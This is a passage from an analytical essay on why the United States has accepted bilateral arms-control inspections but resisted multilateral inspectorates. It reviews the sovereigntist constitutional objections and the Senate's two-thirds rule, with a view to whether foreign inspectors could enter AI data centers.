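# Why the United States Resists Multilateral Inspection, and Whether It Would Admit Foreign Inspectors to AI Companies

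## What the United States has accepted and refused, and how to test an explanation

On-site inspection is a visit by outside officials to a facility to check that a state is keeping an agreement. American governments have asked for it in some form since 1946, but they have been less consistent about accepting inspections themselves. The United States has let Soviet officers monitor the gate of a rocket factory in Utah but has refused to let an international body send teams to its biological laboratories.

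An agreement between states to limit the most advanced AI would need a way to check what happens inside data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reasons that even checks built into the computer chips would presumably require inspectors to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. Many of the data centers, and many of the companies that use them, are American. Whether Washington would admit inspectors depends on why it has accepted or refused inspection before, and scholars and officials give quite different reasons.

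The Utah case came out of the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Hercules Plant No. 1, in Magna, had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles, the Pershing II. It became the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history on the Federation of American Scientists site. From July 1988, the Soviet inspectors worked in 24-hour shifts, walked the two-mile fence and watched every vehicle that left. If a truck was big enough to hold a missile stage, they used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check its cargo against the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage, according to another chapter on the site.

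The inspectors went home in 2001, according to the local history page *Russian Inspection Station*, after the maximum of thirteen years that the treaty allowed. That July, Ambassador Donald Mahley told a negotiating group in Geneva that the United States would not support a draft protocol adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 ban on germ weapons. He said the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

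The Soviet team had rights at the missile plant's fence and exits, but not free access to its production halls. This helps explain why the United States accepted inspectors at a missile contractor, even though it would seem to have more to hide than a vaccine maker. Treaties differ so much in what they let inspectors do that "accepted inspection" means little without specifying which kind.

### Kinds of inspection

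A routine inspection is a scheduled or periodic visit to a site that the state has itself declared. The standard example is a visit to a declared chemical plant by the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also count as routine. They came at short notice and the host did not know which base would be next, but it knew the list of bases from which the inspectors would choose. Each side had a quota of 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* divides these into ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that might hold only non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers.

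A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspect site, declared or not, at another party's request. Under the CWC, any member state may ask the OPCW to launch one on another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as the complement to routine visits, since a state that cheats is unlikely to declare the site where it does so. Challenge inspections are a much larger concession for the host than routine visits, because no company or laboratory can be sure that it will never receive a team.

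Some arrangements fall between the two. The continuous watch at Magna was neither periodic nor prompted by suspicion. The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and wider access than ordinary nuclear safeguards do. It lets the agency visit certain undeclared locations without waiting for another state to complain.

Managed access means rules that let the inspected side protect secrets by covering objects or by limiting or negotiating what inspectors see. Under New START, for example, an inspector could pick one missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) as long as their number remained evident. The inspector could check the number of warheads, which the treaty limited, while learning little about their design.

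The American version of the Additional Protocol allows both managed access, in which inspectors visit a place but the two sides argue about what they see, and exclusion, which keeps inspectors away altogether. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) that the United States may manage access around activities "with direct national security significance", and may also decide that the agreement does not apply to them at all.

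The last distinction is who sends the inspectors. In a bilateral inspection, two states inspect each other with their own officials, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Nearly every right was reciprocal. Americans monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues in Utah were doing, and the American commanders flew to Magna to find out. In a multilateral inspection, an international body or officials from many states do the inspecting. An inspectorate is the organization that employs and sends the inspectors. The IAEA and the OPCW are the inspectorates that matter most for the American record.

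### The record

Nine decisions make up most of the evidence. "Accepted" means the United States admitted inspectors on the same terms as the other side. "Accepted with limits" means it added protections of its own, beyond those available to every party.

| Year | Agreement | Who would inspect | Inspection on American soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | A new United Nations authority | Accepted on paper: Washington proposed it, Moscow opposed it, and it never took effect |
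| 1987 | INF Treaty (signed December 1987; Senate consent May 1988) | Soviet Union, then Russia | Accepted |
| 1991 | START (signed 1991; in force 1994; expired 2009) | Soviet Union, then Russia | Accepted |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention (signed 1993; Senate consent April 1997) | OPCW | Accepted with limits |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (signed 1996; Senate rejection October 1999) | A new test-ban organization | Refused, along with the rest of the treaty |
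| 2001 | BWC protocol (American rejection July 2001) | A new international body | Refused |
| 2004 | Verification of a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | Undecided | Refused in July 2004; position reversed in 2009 |
| 2004 | Additional Protocol (signed 1998; Senate consent March 2004; in force January 2009) | IAEA | Accepted with limits |
| 2010 | New START (in force February 2011; expired February 2026) | Russia | Accepted |

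Some of these entries deserve less weight than others. The Baruch Plan, for example, is evidence only that the United States offered to host inspectors. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have placed dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority with powers of inspection. The United States then held the only atomic bombs and proposed to keep them until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would not agree, so nobody found out whether Congress or the weapons laboratories would have let the inspectors in.

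The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) relies mainly on remote sensors, with on-site inspection as a backup for suspicious events. The U.S. Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51. Because the treaty included both a permanent ban on testing and inspections, the vote alone doesn't show whether senators objected to the ban, the inspections, or both.

The 2004 entry on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear weapon, is a different kind of refusal. The United States still wanted the treaty but no longer believed that anyone could verify compliance with it. Sanders (2004), in *'[E]ffective verification of an FMCT is not achievable'*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a policy review had raised serious concerns about verification. The United States was therefore declining inspection for every country, including itself.

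Even with those cautions, the record differs sharply between bilateral and multilateral agreements. All three bilateral agreements appear as plain acceptances. Of the six multilateral ones, the United States refused three, accepted two with protections of its own, and proposed one that came to nothing. It has never hosted a multilateral inspectorate on the same terms it wanted for everyone else.

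The bilateral inspections have ended. The United States and Russia each carried out their full 18 New START inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The two governments paused the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. After the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Daryl Kimball reported in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way with Russia or China. Of the nine agreements, only the CWC and the Additional Protocol still oblige the United States to admit inspectors, and international organizations run the inspections under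 both.

### Six rival explanations

- Sovereigntism is the view that international law and institutions threaten American self-government and should bind the United States only narrowly. Spiro (2000), in *The New Sovereigntists*, blamed a newly respectable school of legal scholars and policy analysts for a run of American refusals.
- The Senate's rule on treaties requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent, so 34 of them can stop what the president and a majority want.
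- The defense establishment and industry bear the costs of a visit, in secrets and in disruption, and they have the ear of the officials who write the American position.
- Fear of espionage rests on the suspicion that an inspector may also be working for a foreign intelligence service.
- Great-power position lets a country with its own satellites and plenty of leverage demand rules for others and bargain its way out of them at home.
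- Public opinion may be hostile to foreign inspectors, or politicians may believe that it is.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Baker's review of nuclear negotiations found pressures to protect state and commercial secrets, hold down costs, avoid new legislation and respect sovereignty, among others. The useful question is therefore which pressure, had it been absent, would have changed the result.

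Official statements are a poor guide to that. In one speech, Mahley objected that the BWC protocol would not catch cheats, endangered biodefense work, exposed trade secrets, and ignored what the United States needed for ratification. An advocate of almost any of the six explanations could quote him. A government turning down a treaty has good reason to list every objection it can find and no reason to rank them. A better test uses facts that an observer can check without relying on the government's account of its motives.

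### Four facts that separate the explanations

An explanation should first fit the stage at which each agreement failed, whether negotiation, signature, the Senate or implementation. If the Senate's two-thirds rule were the main barrier, presidents would sign inspection agreements that then won a majority in the Senate but not two-thirds. None of the nine cases fits this pattern. The CTBT did not win even a simple majority, and the BWC protocol and fissile material verification failed before there was anything to sign.

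This counts against the Senate explanation, though less than it seems to. Negotiators know that a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and they may abandon a draft because they expect it to fall short. Mahley said that his delegation had spelled out the requirements for ratification throughout the talks and that the draft violated them. The early failure therefore doesn't rule out the Senate's influence, though a Senate defeat with 60 votes in favor would have come close to proving it.

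Trouble during implementation points to a different explanation, that agencies worry about particular secrets at particular sites. The Senate consented to the Additional Protocol in March 2004, but the agreement did not take effect until January 6, 2009, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. Crail, in *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*, traced the gap to a condition in the Senate's consent that the president first certify that managed-access procedures were in force. Congress passed the necessary legislation only in 2006, and then the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and State and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to adopt their own rules. People who objected to foreign inspectors on principle would have had little reason to write these procedures.

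The second fact is who objected first. A company worried about its trade secrets may borrow a constitutional argument, and a constitutional lawyer may cite the company's worry as an example. The order of the objections helps to show which was original and which was added for support. It can also rule out some explanations. Mahley said that American delegates had voiced their doubts about the BWC protocol since the opening sessions in 1995, under President Clinton. The arrival of the George W. Bush administration in 2001 therefore cannot explain the doubts, although it may explain why they hardened into a refusal.

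The test's weakness is that it relies on an incomplete record. Senators and scholars object in public, while weapons laboratories and companies can object in private meetings, and Baker notes that the sources on nuclear negotiations leave out many details. The first objector on record may therefore be only the first who needed to object publicly.

The third factor is whether the treaty is with a single rival or a world body. This factor distinguishes between the explanations better than any other. If fear of spying governed American decisions, the United States should have been least willing to admit Soviet officers, yet it admitted them. The sovereignty explanation predicts that the United States would accept inspection by a rival more readily than by a world body, because a treaty with one rival creates no international authority over Americans. The great-power explanation fits the same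 order, because Moscow could offer access to its own missile plants in return, which a world body could not. The two-thirds rule does not explain a preference for either, because it applies to both sorts of treaty.

The type of site changes along with the counterpart, so the pattern also fits the view that industry drives the refusals. Soviet and Russian inspectors went to missile bases and to a plant that made rocket motors for the government, while the OPCW goes to commercial chemical works and the BWC protocol would have reached drug companies. The CTBT and the fissile material treaty help a little to separate the two explanations, since their inspectors would have been interested mainly in test sites and in plants that make or once made weapons material. The United States refused those two as well, which suggests that commercial secrets are not the only reason.

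The fourth fact to establish is whether limits on access were enough to win consent. If they were, the objection was to a drawback of inspection that negotiation could reduce. If no limit was enough, the objectors either opposed inspection on principle or saw no benefit that would justify it. In the CWC case, the U.S. Senate (1997) required a warrant for any inspection that the owner resisted and barred the transfer of samples to foreign laboratories. It then consented by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Additional Protocol passed with its exclusion. Both outcomes are hard to reconcile with a strict sovereigntism that would keep foreign inspectors out on any terms.

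The executive branch justified both refusals by arguing that inspection would achieve too little for its risks and expense. Mahley granted that the BWC text included elements the United States had demanded, but said that no modification would make its mechanisms work. On fissile material, *The Fissban* (du Preez, 2005) quotes the American position that effective verification would require inspections extensive enough to compromise core security interests, and would cost too much for many countries. These arguments may have been sincere or convenient, but neither is a claim that foreign inspectors are illegitimate.

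Counting consent as success can be misleading, because consent can come with limits that allow very little inspection. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reassured senators that the IAEA understood that the United States could legally have nuclear weapons and that there was therefore little for it to discover. The committee added that every IAEA inspection in the country since 1993 had taken place at Washington's request, to safeguard material no longer needed for defense. The United States gave up little by agreeing to those inspections, so its consent is weak evidence that it would accept visits to places where inspectors might find something it wanted to keep.

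The four facts provide little evidence about public opinion, because any influence voters had would appear in the record as the objections of senators and presidents. That part of the argument has to rest on polls.

### Nine cases that lean on one another

Nine cases are too few to test six explanations well. A partisan of any explanation can, with a little ingenuity, make it fit seven or eight cases and find special circumstances for the rest.

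The number of independent cases is also smaller than nine. New START replaced START, and as Baker points out, the two governments tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they applied them to long-range ones. The three bilateral acceptances look more like one decision renewed twice than three separate choices. The negotiators of the BWC protocol modeled it on the CWC, so American experience with the CWC influenced the argument over the protocol. The Additional Protocol amended an earlier safeguards agreement, which grew out of a promise President Johnson made in 1967. Four or five independent decisions is probably a fairer count, and with so few, counting how many an explanation gets right can't settle much.

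Comparisons are more informative when few factors change, as in the case of the fissile material treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy* notes that the United States had urged negotiations since 1995. It gave up on verification in 2004, but by July 2009 it had accepted a negotiating mandate that required "effective verification". Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, complained that the Obama administration had not explained why its predecessor's conclusions were wrong. The president changed between 2004 and 2009, while the two-thirds rule stayed the same and the country's secrets and its rank among the powers changed little. This is decent evidence that the beliefs of the people in office matter, but agreeing to negotiate is a small commitment, and no treaty or inspections followed.

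A second comparison holds the president and the constitutional rule constant. The Bush administration rejected multilateral inspection under the BWC protocol in July 2001, but in May 2002 it asked the Senate to consent to such inspection under the Additional Protocol. A general dislike of international bodies cannot explain both decisions, but the differences between the two agreements might. The Additional Protocol came with an exclusion that Washington could invoke for itself, and American acceptance helped persuade other countries to sign.

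The list also leaves out anything that was never negotiated. If diplomats expected the United States to refuse inspections and so proposed a weaker agreement, or none, the list would not show it. The nine recorded decisions may therefore make the United States look more willing to host inspectors than it has been.

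## The sovereigntist legal case against foreign inspectors and its critics

Sovereigntists object that an OPCW inspector in an American chemical plant exercises power over Americans without answering to any American voter. Most other objections to inspection concern what the inspector might see. A company can cover a machine and a government can put a building off limits, but neither step changes whom the inspector works for.

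The sovereigntist argument is older than arms inspection. In November 1919 and again in March 1920, the Senate failed to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which would have brought the United States into the League of Nations. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Massachusetts Republican who led the opposition, would have joined on conditions, chiefly that the League could not commit American forces without a vote of Congress. William Borah of Idaho and the other "Irreconcilables" would not have joined on any terms. Limits on inspection can likewise satisfy some of its opponents, while others reject it on any terms.

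In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down a similar law that Congress passed without a treaty. Three decades later, Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to limit treaties. His supporters had concluded from the case that a treaty could give Congress powers that the Constitution withheld, and they feared that United Nations human rights agreements would override state laws, including segregation laws. Bricker's amendment would have let a treaty become domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. President Eisenhower fought it, and in February 1954 a weaker version fell one vote short in the Senate.

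According to Spiro, this tradition was too close to conspiracy theory and isolationism to attract policy elites during the Cold War. By 2000, its supporters included professors at Berkeley, Chicago, Cornell and Virginia. These "new sovereigntists" wanted the United States to stay engaged with the world but thought it could accept the agreements that served it and decline the rest. Spiro called this approach "international law a la carte".

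### What the new sovereigntists argued

Spiro divided the sovereigntists' case into attacks on the content of international law, on how it is made, and on the idea that the United States has to take part.

Sovereigntists called international rules vague and intrusive. Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at Chicago, asked whether a human rights treaty's ban on discrimination by "status" would cover weight, beauty or intelligence. John Bolton of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that "for virtually every area of public policy, there is a globalist proposal". He thought these proposals were all meant to reduce the autonomy of nations, particularly the United States.

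The new sovereigntists objected that unelected people make international rules. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, opposed handing rulemaking to international organizations "that lack American openness and accountability". The sovereigntists also argued that the United States keeps its promises while countries such as Iraq and North Korea sign agreements and ignore them, so a treaty constrains only the United States.

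Finally, they argued that the United States may stay out of international regimes and sometimes must. Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist at Cornell, wrote that a country so rich and strong "can afford to safeguard its sovereignty", because others want access to its markets and will adapt. Curtis Bradley of the University of Virginia argued that accepting human rights treaties without conditions would violate the constitutional division of power between the federal government and the states. Bradley and Goldsmith argued in a 1997 *Harvard Law Review* article that federal courts should not enforce the norms of international law. Spiro treats that article as the start of the movement.

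Spiro answered each objection. He argued that the Constitution's promises of due process and equal protection were also vague until the Supreme Court refined them, that member governments usually control international organizations tightly, and that countries do not repeal their homicide laws because some murderers escape punishment. He also predicted that the United States would end up complying regardless of what its lawyers thought, because foreign consumers and investors would punish American companies and states. This prediction has done badly in arms inspection, where a quarter of a century later the Senate has still not consented to the CTBT and the BWC still has no inspectors.

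Only part of the sovereigntist case applies to inspection. The complaint about vagueness does not fit the CWC, which even specifies which vehicles inspectors may examine at the gate. The more serious charges are that the inspectors are unaccountable and that the Constitution forbids what they do.

John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, made the broadest version of the accountability charge in his book *Sovereignty or Submission*. According to Patrick's summary in *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay*, Fonte argues that legitimate authority comes from the consent of the governed, so the democratic nation-state is superior to any other political form, and that the American Constitution recognizes no authority above itself. Fonte accepts "international" cooperation, in which sovereign states negotiate the rules. He rejects "transnational" cooperation, in which networks of judges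 and lawyers settle the rules among themselves, and "supranational" cooperation, in which states hand authority to a body above them.

An inspectorate is hard to classify in this scheme. The CWC is international because sovereign states negotiated it and the Senate consented to it. But the OPCW's staff choose which plants to visit without asking those states again, which looks somewhat supranational. In 2013 Fonte wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, "The War of Law", with Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, and Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush. They mainly objected to the use of courts and legal theory to bring in rules that the Senate had never approved. That objection would not apply to a ratified inspection treaty, but Kyl and Feith had both opposed the CWC in the 1990s.

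### Entry without a warrant

In 1996 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the CWC was constitutional. The simplest objection was that it let foreigners search private property without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to rest on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of wrongdoing, and to describe the place to be searched and the things sought. Routine CWC inspections are not based on any suspicion. Yoo's 1998 article on the treaty, *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, cites a congressional estimate that 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection.

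Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law review article of the same year, added that the treaty's searches were too ineffective to justify their breadth. He relied on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for state office to pass a drug test. The candidates chose the test date, so a drug user could abstain beforehand. Rotunda saw the same flaw in the CWC's rules for challenge inspections. Inspectors could examine vehicles leaving a site, but not personal passenger cars, so a cheat could hide the chemicals in the trunk of a car. The argument is clever, but the flaw could be fixed by searching the cars as well, and Rotunda would not have wanted broader searches.

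Barry Kellman, a law professor, and Edward Tanzman replied to the treaty's critics in a 1994 paper. Kellman thought courts would tolerate more intrusion because the inspections were meant mainly to verify compliance and only secondarily to punish anyone. Tanzman suggested that Congress could forbid courts to stop an inspection and let owners sue for damages afterward. He also pointed to a line of cases allowing officials to inspect heavily regulated industries without a warrant if the rules limit the inspectors' discretion.

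Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, attacked all three in his testimony to the subcommittee. He said that a search without a warrant violates rights whether or not a prosecution follows, and that paying damages for it treats the Fourth Amendment like the Fifth, which lets the government take property if it pays for it. He thought the doctrine behind the regulated-industry cases was "pernicious to the core", and he agreed with Yoo that the CWC probably failed the Supreme Court's test anyway. The critics had the stronger argument on damages, because proposing to stop judges from blocking unconstitutional searches means conceding that some of the searches may be unconstitutional.

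Congress settled the matter in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998. The law, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, requires the American government to ask the owner's permission first. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the kind of inspection.

- For a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if a government affidavit shows that the treaty is in force, that the site is one that has to report data, and that the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures in choosing it. For most kinds of plant, the affidavit must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. For the less dangerous categories of chemicals, it must show that the visit will not take the national total above 20.
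- For a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. It has to give the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied, along with any other evidence of a violation.

This met the Fourth Amendment objection as the courts understood it, since the Supreme Court had accepted administrative warrants for workplace safety inspections in 1978. The Court reasoned that a neutral plan for choosing sites can replace suspicion of a particular site. Pilon's objection remained, because he believed that the amendment required particular facts about a particular place.

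Pilon had anticipated a fix of this kind and argued that the more constitutional Americans made the treaty, the less it would serve its purpose. This seems wrong for routine inspections, since a judge who receives a proper affidavit has to issue the warrant. But he had a point about challenge inspections, which are meant to check suspicions that nobody can yet prove. Another government may be unable or unwilling to show an American judge enough evidence for probable cause.

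### Inspectors whom no president appoints

Yoo thought the Constitution's Appointments Clause posed a deeper problem than the warrant question. The clause requires the president to nominate "Officers of the United States" and the Senate to confirm them, although Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is such an officer. In Yoo's reading, the clause is meant to ensure that voters can always trace power back to somebody they elected.

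Yoo concluded that OPCW inspectors in American factories do the work of federal law enforcement officers without being appointed as such. As he described it, they decide what to examine, read documents, interview employees and run tests, and federal law makes it an offense to obstruct them. The organization's staff choose the site, sometimes at random, and need not explain the choice to any American. If the inspectors abuse their power, the president cannot fire them and Congress cannot cut off their funds.

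The Clinton Justice Department replied that the clause applies only to people who already hold a federal job. Yoo answered that Congress could then escape the clause whenever it liked, for example by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to the members of Common Cause, a private advocacy group, or by handing courts-martial to the American Bar Association. This is the best argument in his article, and the Justice Department needed to answer it.

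A partial answer came in January 2025, when the Office of Legal Counsel issued *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025). The opinion limits the clause to continuing positions that are part of the federal government "for constitutional purposes". Whether a body such as Amtrak is part of the government depends on whether the government created and controls it, whatever Congress calls it. A private body outside the government may have significant duties under federal law only if a federal agency supervises it, so Congress could not simply hand an agency's powers to a private group.

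The opinion's reasoning favors international inspectors, though it does not discuss them. The United States does not control the OPCW, so the organization's staff would not seem to hold federal positions. The opinion also cites a part of *Buckley* that is unhelpful to Yoo, where the Court held that the election commission's powers to investigate and gather information were not significant authority. Inspectors mostly investigate and report. Yoo's best answer is that inspectors also enter private property, while a commission asking for information does not.

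None of this binds the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) notes that the Court has never decided whether someone can lawfully exercise significant federal authority without holding an office that Congress created. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that doing so violates the Constitution. A company that wanted to keep inspectors out would have a serious argument, though probably not a winning one.

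The 1998 law met much of Yoo's objection, partly through a method he had suggested. He had proposed basing inspections on the owner's consent, so that the inspectors' right to enter would not come from federal power. Under the law, inspectors enter with the owner's consent or, if the owner refuses, on an order that the American government requests from an American judge. The U.S. Code also requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The president may object to any individual inspector, and no court may review the objection.

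Yoo had also complained that no American official could block the organization's choice of site. Another section of the law lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection might threaten national security. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise of "unimpeded access" for inspectors, but it gives an elected American the final decision. The OPCW still picks the plants and hires the inspectors, so the provision does not resolve objections to either practice.

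The clause also doesn't explain why Americans treated the OPCW differently from Moscow. A Soviet officer measuring trucks in Utah was no more an officer of the United States than an OPCW chemist is. In 1988, legal scholars were already asking whether the Constitution limited on-site inspection, but the Soviet team arrived that year anyway. The Soviet inspectors had narrower rights than the OPCW's, but they were just as foreign.

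### Power given to bodies that no American elects

Even if the argument about appointments fails, opponents can still argue that Congress has given away power it had no right to give. Pilon argued that the federal government has only the powers the people delegated to it, and that they never authorized it to pass those powers on to foreign officials. McGinnis (2009) saw the same tension in international administration generally. Global problems such as climate change push governments to rely on international agents, but legal authority still comes from national sovereignty, and Western countries developed their constraints on officials with domestic agents in mind.

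The formal doctrine behind this objection is weak. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it states an objective, a method and an intelligible standard. Yoo acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not struck down such a delegation since the New Deal. He found more support in two cases from 1935 and 1936, in which the Court refused to let private industry groups write binding codes for their competitors. He argued that delegating power to a body outside the government is worse than delegating it to an agency, because neither Congress nor the public can supervise an outside body.

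Those cases apply poorly to inspection. The industry groups made rules, while the OPCW's inspectors gather facts about compliance with rules that the United States has already accepted. If they find a violation, only American prosecutors and courts can punish the company. The inspectors are not formally subordinate to a federal agency, but the 1998 law makes them depend on American officials at most steps. A federal office notifies the owner, and government employees escort the team.

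The objection would be much stronger against an inspectorate that could order a plant to close or a project to stop. Yoo expected the CWC to become a model for treaties on the environment, labor and human rights, and some of his concern was about what those later treaties might do. A treaty could reduce that concern by limiting the inspectorate to finding facts and leaving enforcement to the host country's courts.

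### Treaties and the powers of Congress

A case about the CWC brought Bricker's complaint about *Missouri v. Holland* back to the Supreme Court. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, had put chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. Federal prosecutors charged her under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon. Bond argued that the law did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, Congress had no power to pass it. The Justice Department answered that the power to make treaties was justification enough, The New York Times reported.

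In June 2014 the Court ruled 9 to 0 for Bond, but the justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts and five others found that the law did not apply to her. Hakimi (2014) explains in *The Bond Court's Institutional Truce* that they avoided the constitutional question by requiring Congress to say clearly when it means to punish "purely local crimes". In *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, Dodge (2014) counted only three justices, Thomas, Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito, who would have enforced limits on the treaty power itself. Only Scalia and Thomas would have narrowed Congress's power to carry out treaties.

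The law professors Golove and Lederman (2014) concluded in *Stepping back from the precipice in Bond* that *Bond* had left the constitutional status quo in place. Rosenkranz, in *Justice Scalia's masterful concurrence in Bond v. United States*, thought the majority's point "relatively uninteresting" and celebrated the three justices who had reached the constitutional question. Golove and Lederman's reading of the law is right, since *Missouri v. Holland* survived, but it is less secure as a forecast because four of the nine justices who decided *Bond* had left the Court by 2022.

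The outcome matters little for inspection, though. Bond's case was about a domestic crime, and the warrant procedure played no part in it. Even without a treaty, Congress can regulate companies that do business across state lines, and that power covers most places an arms inspector would want to see. Long before Bond, Justice Hugo Black answered the converse worry, that a treaty could take away an American's constitutional rights. He wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the restraints of the Constitution. The CWC warrants apply that principle.

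### The critics' wider case

Critics of the movement also reject its idea of sovereignty. In a 1923 case about a German canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to treat a treaty as an abandonment of sovereignty, and described the right to enter into international engagements as "an attribute of State sovereignty". On this view, a state that could not bind itself by treaty would be less free than other states, just as a person who could not sign a binding contract would be less free than other people. Abram and Antonia Chayes developed the idea in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the book Yoo answers in his title. Oona Hathaway of Yale has reasoned similarly about delegating authority to international bodies, stressing that states consent to it. Her colleague Harold Koh, later the State Department's legal adviser, has argued that countries come to follow international rules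 by helping to make and interpret them.

Patrick argued on practical grounds that voluntarily delegating limited powers, for instance to curb the spread of weapons of mass destruction, can protect Americans without threatening their democracy. He also thought that Fonte's own examples undermined the alarm about the United States losing control of its laws, because they showed how easily it could reject or qualify international commitments. Its delegation walked out of a 2001 United Nations conference on racism because it disliked the text, and the country attaches reservations when it joins treaties.

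This reply works better against Fonte than against Yoo. Consent explains why the United States may bind itself, but Yoo asked which Americans have to approve each use of power afterward. A government can consent to an arrangement that its constitution forbids. The 1998 law is a better answer to him than any theory of sovereignty.

Critics also charge that sovereigntists apply their principles selectively. When Bolton and Yoo urged Congress to defend the Senate's role in treaties, Reason's *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption* pointed out that they excused trade agreements that had bypassed that role but objected to climate agreements. Rotunda made a similar complaint about the other side, noting that liberals who defended the Fourth Amendment elsewhere supported a treaty that put it at risk. This selectivity doesn't make either argument wrong, but it suggests that the people making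 these arguments often decided first whether they liked the agreement.

Spiro may have overstated the movement's influence. He credited it with a long list of refusals, including the Senate's rejection of the CTBT and President Clinton's decision not to sign the ban on land mines. But Clinton's stated reason on land mines was the defense of South Korea, which had nothing to do with the sovereigntists' legal arguments. American negotiators were also voicing doubts about BWC inspections in 1995, two years before the article that Spiro called the opening salvo. The constitutional questions were older still. Yoo himself credits Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, with identifying many of them in a 1958 book.

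The 1998 law contains further evidence that interests other than sovereignty were at work. It bars inspectors from looking at pricing, sales, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it, which is a protection companies would ask for. Congress also barred employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from accompanying the inspectors. Sovereignty cannot be the reason, since both agencies are American. More likely, companies did not want their own regulators to come in with the foreign inspectors.

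Several sovereigntists later held office under George W. Bush. Bolton ran arms control at the State Department, Feith ran policy at the Pentagon, and Yoo advised the Justice Department. Their writings are consistent with the administration's rejection of the BWC protocol, but the administration still backed the Additional Protocol a year later, so sovereigntist ideas alone cannot have decided its policy.

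### What the sovereigntist account predicts

If principle drives American refusals, we would expect some of the people who can block an agreement to object to any world inspectorate, even one limited by warrants, escorts and managed access, because those limits do not change whom the inspectors work for. We would expect them to object as strongly to a visit that exposes nothing as to one that endangers secrets.

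Sovereigntists would oppose an international team in an American data center even if its members could only read a sealed meter. A promise to protect trade secrets would be more likely to persuade the company than the sovereigntists. In 1997, 26 senators, including Jesse Helms of North Carolina, voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention despite the conditions attached to it. Some of them doubted that the treaty would work, so not all were opposed on principle, as Senator William Borah had been to the League of Nations. Because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, the opponents needed only eight more votes to block it.

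## The Senate's two-thirds rule and who can stop a treaty

Opponents can stop a treaty without a Senate vote. They can keep it in committee, threaten to use up days of the Senate's time, or convince the president that submitting it would be wasted effort. The two-thirds requirement makes these tactics easier because everyone knows in advance that 34 senators can defeat the treaty. On this account, the United States rejects inspection because its Constitution lets a minority of senators block it, even if the majority supports it.

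### From the president's desk to the final vote

Lawyers call an agreement that needs the Senate's consent an Article II treaty, after the part of the Constitution that sets the rule. Presidents also make binding agreements in other ways. After signing an Article II treaty, the president decides whether and when to send it to the Senate. The transmittal letter explains the treaty and mentions any laws Congress would have to pass to carry it out.

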